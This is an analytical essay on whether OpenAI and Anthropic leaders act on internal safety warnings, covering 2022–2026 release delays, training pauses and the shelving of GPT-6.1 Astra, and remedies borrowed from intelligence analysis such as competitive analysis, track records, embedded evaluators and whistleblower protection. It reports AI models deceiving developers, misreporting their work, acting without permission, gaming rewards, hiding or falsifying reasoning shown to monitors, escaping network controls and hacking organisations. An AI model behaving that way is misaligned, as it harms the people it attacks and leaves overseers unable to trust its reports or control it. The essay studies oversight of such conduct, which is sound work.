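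OpenAI gave other critics a reasoned answer. In February 2026, safety experts said the company had skipped a safeguard that its own rules required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it rated as a "High" cybersecurity risk. The safeguard was meant to catch a model that deceived its developers or worked against them. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. Nolan (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the models in that attack clearly could work this way and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI may have been right about the February model but unprepared for its successors.

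### Warnings that Anthropic and OpenAI acted on before July 2026

Leaders of AI companies had delayed models over safety well before any of these attacks. In the summer of 2022, Dario Amodei decided not to release the first version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and continued testing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that delaying Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But Amodei was already worried, so the case does not show how he treats a warning from someone he doubts.

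A better test came in February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own models, and Anthropic was completing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei postponed the release, and after almost a week of tests the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) summarises this account from Bloomberg, which includes Amodei's remark that the delay was painful.

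The team's fear turned out to be mistaken, but checking it was sensible because the tests took only days and the possible harm was enormous. The safety team prevailed over commercial pressure before anyone had been hurt, but the case is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a warning that would stop a model for a year.

In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model that OpenAI planned to let anyone download and run. He said the company needed to run more safety tests and could not recall the model once it was out. But Aidan Clark, the researcher in charge, added that his team wanted to be proud of the model "along every axis", according to a translated quotation in Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek version of a TechCrunch article. That could include quality as well as safety, and neither man mentioned a particular internal warning.

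### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

OpenAI's 2026 pauses began with Astra, the model the company thought might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI slowed work on it in early August and told the White House its release would be late. A White House official called this voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

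OpenAI gave somewhat different accounts of why it paused training. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had shown how urgent they were. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company's policy also required a pause once a model became a Critical risk. In September OpenAI wrote that it had paused training "after" the attack to improve model isolation, network controls and monitoring. The attack and the finding about Astra came within a few weeks of each other, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the finding alone would have led to the pause.

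The second pause began after a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. Because an incident caused this pause, not a written assessment, it is weak evidence of how leaders treat their assessors. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes for the flaws they had reported, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

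OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that an internal assessment can stop a product. Researchers found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It scored worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. OpenAI did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The company announced on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, that it would not release the model.

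Shelving the model meant giving up one that wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to abandon a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the choice as a trade-off. But a model that misreports its work is also a bad product, so the safety staff and the product staff may both have wanted to shelve it, and a warning is easier to accept when customers would soon have complained about the same fault.

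Outside pressure makes the decision harder to interpret. OpenAI said it was separate from the training pause. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and that Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. An executive who thought the safety team was exaggerating could still have heeded it because ignoring it that week seemed too risky.

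### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic's position also changed in the second half of 2026. In August it insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would use the time to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable. He promised to extend the delay if the work was not finished.

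Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had caused the decision to delay Anthropic's next AI model. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the company also withheld some advanced models from general release because they did not meet its standards, and limited internal use of another while tests continued.

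*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider can verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It adds that the company had already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, in the filing for its public share sale. The author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties.

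The delay may also have harmed Anthropic less than it appeared to. Anthropic released updated versions of its main models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it does make the announcement difficult to treat as a clear sacrifice.

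News reports attribute the decision to Amodei and do not identify any team that had asked for it. The decision shows that he was willing to slow a model for safety, but not that he changed his mind because of an assessment from people he distrusted. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

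### Whether warnings succeeded only after public harm

If leaders act on safety findings only after a disaster, the findings may have had little influence. The table lists the known delays in order and shows whether the company's AI was already publicly known to have attacked anyone.

| Delay | When it began | Length | Known attack beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Summer 2022 | At least three months | No |
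| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About a week | No |
| OpenAI's downloadable model | July 2025 | Open-ended when announced | No |
| Anthropic's Mythos | February 2026 | About four months | No |
| OpenAI's first training pause | August 2026 | Two weeks, longer for some work | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Release cancelled | Yes |
| Anthropic's next model | November 2026 | At least six weeks | Yes |

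Companies have not always waited for public harm before holding back a model. Anthropic held back three models before it disclosed, on 30 July 2026, that its AI had hacked three organisations. Amodei has said that the company probably lost much of a lead of several months by delaying Mythos, though this too is a company's account of its own restraint.

The pattern at OpenAI is less reassuring. The August pause, which Fortune described as the first time the company had stopped any development for safety reasons, came after the attack on Hugging Face. In the clearest example, employees asked for more monitoring months before the attack and said they got nothing, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring afterwards.

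That change does not prove that the executives had been unreasonable. The attack by the company's own agents was strong new evidence that the warning was right, and Astra's abilities were new evidence too. A fairer criticism is that, as far as the reported emails show, the executives did not look for evidence when the employees first wrote. They could have asked for a short test of the monitoring system before deciding, much as Amodei did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

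### Employees' complaints in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. These people said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Several employees said executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit before safety.

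The employees had technical reasons for concern. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including ways around safety controls. Researchers have also relied on monitors to check the reasoning that models write out. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors.

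OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even when doing so was expensive. The spokesperson cited the delay to pretraining, which Amodei announced in his essay six days later. The Axios article cannot have caused that delay, because Anthropic had told investors about it in October.

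The article describes what employees feared their executives would do, but does not identify any assessment the executives had rejected. The companies had not released the models in question. Some employees thought the problems could be solved and others wanted the companies to stop training new models, so an executive could not have followed all of their advice.

"Out of touch" suggests that executives did not fully absorb the warnings, which Sherman Kent distinguished from disbelieving them. It does not imply that they saw the safety staff as a hostile camp. Both chief executives had publicly said much the same as their employees. Amodei had called for slower development, and Altman had praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. The employees' complaint was mainly about whether the executives would act on what they said.

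Two dozen sources are enough to show that more than a few people shared the concern, but not how common it was, because Axios did not choose them at random and people without complaints have less reason to speak to a journalist.

### Which warnings the public hears about

Employees usually contact journalists about warnings that their leaders ignored, while companies usually announce the warnings they followed. The public therefore sees two small, unrepresentative groups of cases, and can infer little from the number in each about how leaders usually behave. The table shows two imaginary companies with opposite habits.

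| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Warnings that leaders act on | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, announced by the company | 4 | 4 |
| Warnings that leaders ignore | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, leaked by employees | 5 | 5 |

A newspaper reader would see four heeded warnings and five ignored ones at each company, although one company's leaders acted on four times as many warnings as the other's. The careless company looks no worse because its employees leak a smaller fraction of what goes wrong. They might leak less if, like Kahn's sources, they feared losing their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

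Like the history of ignored intelligence, this record overrepresents warnings that were followed by disasters. The emails about monitoring became news because OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face. If the tests had gone well, few journalists would have looked for the employees who objected. The record also leaves out small warnings that leaders accepted without announcing it.

These gaps also affect comparisons between companies. All four rejected or resisted warnings described here come from OpenAI, while most of the early delays come from Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders may really have been more cautious, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety. But OpenAI has lost more well-known safety researchers, so it has more former employees willing to talk. The Axios article included complaints from both companies.

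Some accounts are more trustworthy because they are less self-serving than usual. OpenAI admitted overruling its designers on GPT-4o when it could have blamed a technical fault. The statement to Anthropic's investors described the delay as a business risk, in a document where exaggeration could hurt the company. Both accounts deserve more weight than an anonymous complaint or a self-serving press release, though independent records are still needed.

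### Overruling and motive

There is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders have overruled or set aside safety concerns at least twice. The company admits that it launched the GPT-4o update despite its designers' unease, and journalists saw the messages in which employees asked for better monitoring. The evidence that it refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips is also fairly strong, although it is unclear how many chips it owed the team. The advisers' opposition to adult content is a weaker example, because OpenAI had already postponed the feature when the dispute became public.

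There is much less evidence of why the leaders acted as they did. The executives who answered the emails cited a deadline, and OpenAI later cited users' approval as its reason for launching the update. Altman defended adult content on grounds of personal freedom. These are the decision-makers' own explanations, and none involves distrust of the people who gave the warning. The cases most likely to involve distrust are the worsening chip shortage after Sutskever turned against Altman, and Stuckey's irritation with Hacktron. But the shortage has several other explanations, and Hacktron's members were outsiders whose finding OpenAI eventually rewarded.

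No published message shows an executive dismissing a safety assessment because the safety team wrote it. This is only slight evidence that such dismissals are rare, because few executives would put the thought in writing. Suppose an observer thinks distrust is equally likely to be common or rare at a company, and that an incriminating message would have a one-in-ten chance of becoming public if distrust were common and no chance if it were rare. Finding no such message should lower the observer's estimate that distrust is common only from 50 to 47 per cent.

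The most informative case would be a safety team and a product team reporting the same fault in the same model and getting different responses from the executive. None of the known cases fits this description. In the GPT-4o decision, the designers and the users disagreed, and in the dispute over monitoring, nobody has reported that a product manager asked for the same precautions.

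## Arrangements meant to make distrusted assessments count

An organisation cannot order its chief executive to trust a rival department, but it can change how she receives the department's memo. It can show her more of the reasoning, give her evidence of the writers' reliability, move the assessment or the decision to someone else, or protect the writers from her. Some of these remedies give her a better reason to believe the memo, while others only ensure that it reaches her or make it harder for her to ignore.

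### Standards and recorded dissents

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has detailed rules about what analysts should show readers of American intelligence. Analysts must describe how credible their sources are, including the sources' motives and possible bias. They must separate information from assumptions, explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong, and assess other plausible explanations. They should also name developments that would change their judgment.

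These rules address distrust because a suspicious reader can check the argument without trusting the people who wrote it. If the warning in the rival department's memo is based on the assumption that criminals would find the fault within a day, an executive who thinks a month is more realistic can work out how much of the warning still holds.

The rules also require analysts to point out significant disagreements between agencies to readers. Curlee credits the rules with protecting footnoted dissents and competitive analysis, but their text mentions neither. A recorded dissent can also have no effect, as when the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate left out who had doubted the aluminium tubes.

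Little public evidence exists on how well analysts follow the standards. Each agency must grade its own work against them, but van Gelder (2019) noted in *The ODNI Rating Scale* that the document describing the grading scale did not appear to be public. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf reminds colleagues that the law requires these standards and asks whether they all pay attention to them. Even excellent grades would not show that policymakers believed the analysts' assessments, because the grades measure only whether analysts followed the standards.

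Agencies can also counter distrust by publishing an assessment under a joint name, which makes it harder to dismiss as the work of one faction. Robert Gates told CIA analysts in 1992 that their work counted because it represented the considered view of the entire intelligence community, according to *How Do I Deal With Politicization?*, a textbook chapter for analysts. Recording dissents partly undoes this advantage, because a reader who distrusts the State Department can identify its dissent and ignore it.

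### Competing teams and devil's advocates

A leader who doubts one team can have another examine the same evidence, a practice intelligence officers call *competitive analysis*. This helps if she trusts the second team for its skill rather than because she expects it to agree with her. Team B's panel on Soviet aims did not meet this condition because its members already shared the critics' suspicions.

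In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed a more balanced arrangement. Under *multiple advocacy*, officials who favour different options argue them in front of the president, who decides after hearing them all. George set three conditions:

1. No side has a large advantage in information, skill, staff or influence.
2. The president or a senior aide takes part and keeps the debate fair.
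3. There is enough time for the sides to answer one another.

The aide, whom George called the custodian, strengthens the weaker side, finds someone to argue for unpopular options and arranges independent checks of disputed evidence. The custodian should not campaign for an option himself, because the other advocates would stop trusting him to be fair.

George relied on advocates' opponents to expose weak claims, rather than expecting the advocates to be impartial, so a president can learn from a faction he distrusts. But this works only if the opponents understand the evidence. A product team that cannot interpret the safety team's tests can cast doubt on them without finding a real fault.

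The first condition is also hard to meet. George Ball could argue against the Vietnam War, but his opponents had the Pentagon's staff and figures. Alexander George based his case on the history of foreign policy, so nobody can say how much better presidents would have decided if they had followed his advice.

An option that requires fewer resources is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. Nobody suspects him of wanting the plan to fail. But he would object to a good plan as readily as to a bad one, so his objection is not evidence that the plan is bad (it has a likelihood ratio of 1). Only his arguments can give the executive a reason to change her mind.

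Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in experiments published in 2001. A member of a group disagreed with the others, either because that was his real opinion or because the experimenters had openly asked him to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated more and better thinking than devil's advocacy did, even when the others knew that the devil's advocate believed what he was saying. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

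Appointing a devil's advocate can still be better than having no disagreement. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process. An executive who wants to understand a rival department's objection should therefore invite the person who raised it to explain it, and appoint a devil's advocate only if no sincere critic is available.

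### Published track records

A published track record gives a sceptic evidence about how reliable the source is. Suppose a sceptical manager thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the safety team is careful and wrongly flags only 20 per cent of safe models, and an 80 per cent chance that it is alarmist and wrongly flags 80 per cent of them.

The team then clears a model that proves safe. A careful team clears 80 per cent of safe models and an alarmist team only 20 per cent, so this result is four times as likely if the team is careful. The manager's odds that it is careful rise from 1:4 to 1:1. Each further safe model the team clears multiplies the odds by four.

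| Safe models the team has cleared in a row | Chance that the team is careful |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One | 50% |
| Two | 80% |
| Three | 94% |

The team's record changes how he should respond to its next warning. Suppose a tenth of models are dangerous, and either kind of team would flag 90 per cent of those. Before the team had any record, a flag would have raised his estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 13 per cent. After three successes, a flag raises it from 10 to 30 per cent. One false alarm would cancel one success, lowering the chance that the team is careful from 94 back to 80 per cent.

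The record in this example shows only that the team does not raise too many false alarms. A team that cleared every model without testing it would have the same three successes. The manager also needs to know how the team did on models that turned out to be dangerous.

That is hard to learn, because when leaders heed a warning, people may never find out whether it was right. Suppose the team examines 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and flags 90 of the dangerous ones and 180 safe ones. If the company withholds every flagged model, the public sees only the 730 that the team cleared. Ten of these cause harm, so people see ten dangers the team missed and none it caught. If the company instead repairs the flagged models and releases them, they work safely, and all 270 flags look like false alarms.

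The company can reduce this problem by continuing to test the original version of a flagged model in a sealed environment. Anthropic ran extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and answered the safety team's question before releasing the model. The team can also make smaller predictions that don't depend on the launch. For example, it can predict that outside engineers will reproduce a fault within a week.

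Scoring can also make a team too cautious. If each mistake damages its credibility, it may report only the dangers it is sure about and omit a plausible but uncertain disaster. ODNI tells analysts not to reduce their risk of being wrong by avoiding difficult judgments.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Before they see any results, the executive and the rival department can agree on what would count as danger. Suppose they decide in May that the company will postpone the launch if testers break into more than three of ten accounts, and in July the testers break into five. The executive can still question whether the testers did their work properly, but she cannot complain that the department invented a standard to stop her product.

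*How Do I Deal With Politicization?* recommends a similar method for intelligence. Analysts and policymakers agree on a list of signs that an event is coming, and perhaps another list of signs that it is not. If most of the signs on the first list have appeared six months later, the analysts can point to a standard both groups accepted before the dispute. The chapter reports that most policymakers find this convincing, but it bases that judgment on experience rather than an experiment.

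A threshold doesn't help against a danger that nobody tests for, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Some thresholds also leave room for judgment about whether a model has crossed them, so decision-makers can still discount the judgment of people they distrust. And unless someone outside the company can enforce the threshold, the people who set it can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

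### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give an outside team lasting access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. The proposal, which SE Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compares these *embedded evaluators* to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

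The two companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was seeking only the right to remove confidential information, not to approve full reports.

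Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR ten days later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal.

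Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it might loosen this rule after SecureBio finished reviewing part of the company's August risk report.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. It signed agreements with METR and three other AI research groups:

- **METR** examines the behaviour of models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
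- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Transluce** spends six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour.
- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

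These limits make it harder to find out whether leaders discount warnings. An evaluator who could read staff messages might have found the emails asking for better monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face, but one who sees only selected models and meets only approved employees probably would not have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the evaluators' staff and choose whom the evaluators interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms Apollo published support the point about interviews.

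Earlier outside work at OpenAI was useful but limited. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of their report, although the researchers said the main findings remained.

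### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outsiders. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page that asks each company for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
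3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outsider, and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The board committee could help a distrusted team because the chief executive would no longer be the only reader of its reports. The directors may share her distrust of the team, but they can compare its report with an outsider's. If both describe the same fault, the directors have little reason to attribute the team's finding to its dislike of the product.

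The voluntary accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose an auditor it expects to like. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The deadline for hiring auditors had not passed by early December, so there was little evidence of whether the audits would change any decision.

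### Whether outsiders escape distrust

METR does not belong to any company's safety or product faction, but critics still see it as taking a side. SE Gyges thinks it is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easily dismissed to restrain the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

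METR takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. But it uses their models for free and employs some of their former staff. Some of its donors are closely linked to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on reducing the risks of AI. David Sacks, who suspects an organised campaign to frighten the public, could therefore see METR as part of the safety camp, while SE Gyges sees it as part of Anthropic's camp.

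METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic controls it. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that speeds up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The criticism could have damaged the goodwill METR needs for future access, so it deserves extra weight from readers who fear that METR is too friendly to Anthropic.

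The same review should impress Sacks less, because he would expect a safety organisation to find fault with reassuring reports. He should give more weight to METR's work when it finds that a danger is smaller than people feared. Any single evaluator is unlikely to convince both critics equally.

Changing who chooses and pays evaluators can make them more reliable. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made several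 changes together, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment alone would achieve. The results also may not carry over fully to AI models, which are harder to assess than factory emissions.

Most evaluators of AI companies work under the older arrangement, in which the company chooses its evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators who have no stake in the company and don't depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

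The comparison with bank supervisors also raises doubts about evaluators' independence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had deferred too much to the banks and had been afraid to speak up. Those supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks. Executives may trust evaluators more if they work inside the company, but working there can also make evaluators less willing to challenge executives and give outsiders more reason to doubt their assessments.

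Amodei has also called for a stronger system, in which qualified outsiders would have to test advanced models and a government agency could block dangerous ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he compared it to aircraft inspection. An executive's distrust would then matter less, because she could not ignore the result and release the model anyway. But officials can be biased too, and Sacks expects politicians to misuse an AI agency.

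### Protecting the people who warn

An assessment cannot influence anyone if analysts are too frightened to write it. American intelligence analysts can take complaints of bias or political pressure to an *ombudsman*, an official who investigates disputes confidentially. The ombudsman at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence can advise analysts, recommend a solution or open an inquiry. Analysts at other agencies must usually try their own agency's procedures first.

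In January 2021 the ombudsman reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee on analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He had found political pressure on work about Russia, and he had found that some analysts of China were reluctant to share their findings because they disliked the administration's policies. John Ratcliffe, then the Director of National Intelligence, cited the finding about China to support his disagreement with most of his analysts. An ombudsman can therefore investigate bias fairly and still produce findings that one side uses to support its position.

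Curlee's main objection is that the ombudsman reports to the organisation whose leaders may be applying the pressure. She would have the ombudsman report to the congressional intelligence committees, with protection against dismissal. She also proposes that Congress:

- put the analytic standards into law
- require written reasons when an agency withdraws or substantially changes an assessment, and preserve any dissents
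- require notice to Congress when the head of the National Intelligence Council loses the job
- let an appeals panel overrule an agency that takes away an official's security clearance

These changes would make it harder to punish an analyst in secret, and they would let other readers find out that an assessment had changed, but they would not make a president trust his analysts. Curlee doubts that any reform can restrain an administration willing to bend the law.

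Formal protection is also slow. In Baghdad in 2005, an hour before he was due to speak to the president, a general sat down at Curlee's computer and deleted a graph showing that attacks were rising, and she printed his version. An ombudsman could not have investigated in time, but the general might have hesitated if he had expected to have to explain himself later.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates. They must inform senior officers and directors every quarter, so a warning can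 reach them even if a manager distrusts its author.

The law would probably not have protected Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more powerful and took his concerns to the public. Its list of recipients also does not include outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and such fear could make even a well-designed evaluation less informative.

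Illinois' SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, requires audits. An auditor can find a problem even if no employee will risk their job to report it. But the audit's value to a sceptical reader depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see.

### Reducing distrust and getting past it

One way to sort these remedies is by what each would do for an executive who has read a rival department's memo but does not believe it.

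| Remedy | Gives her a better reason to believe the memo | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sources and assumptions | Yes, if she can check them | Reveals weak arguments |
| Recorded dissent | Only if it includes the reasons | Shows other readers that experts disagree |
| Multiple advocacy | Yes, if the opponents can test the claims | Gives weaker groups a hearing |
| Devil's advocate | Only through the arguments | Raises objections that nobody else has made |
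| Track record | Yes | May discourage uncertain warnings |
| Threshold fixed in advance | Partly | Makes a warning harder to ignore |
| Outside evaluator | Yes, if she trusts the evaluator | Informs people outside the company |
| Board committee | No | Gives the memo more readers |
| Ombudsman or whistleblower law | No | Helps the warning arrive |

Arrangements that help a warning reach someone who can act on it can also increase distrust. An executive who knows that the safety team may report her to the attorney general has a new reason to see the team as hostile.

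Protection also changes what a warning reveals about its author. Suppose employees who could lose their jobs speak up only if they think the chance of disaster is at least 50 per cent, while protected employees speak up at 10 per cent. The executive will hear about more real dangers, but she can infer less from a complaint alone. She will have to look at the evidence in each one, including those from people she dislikes.
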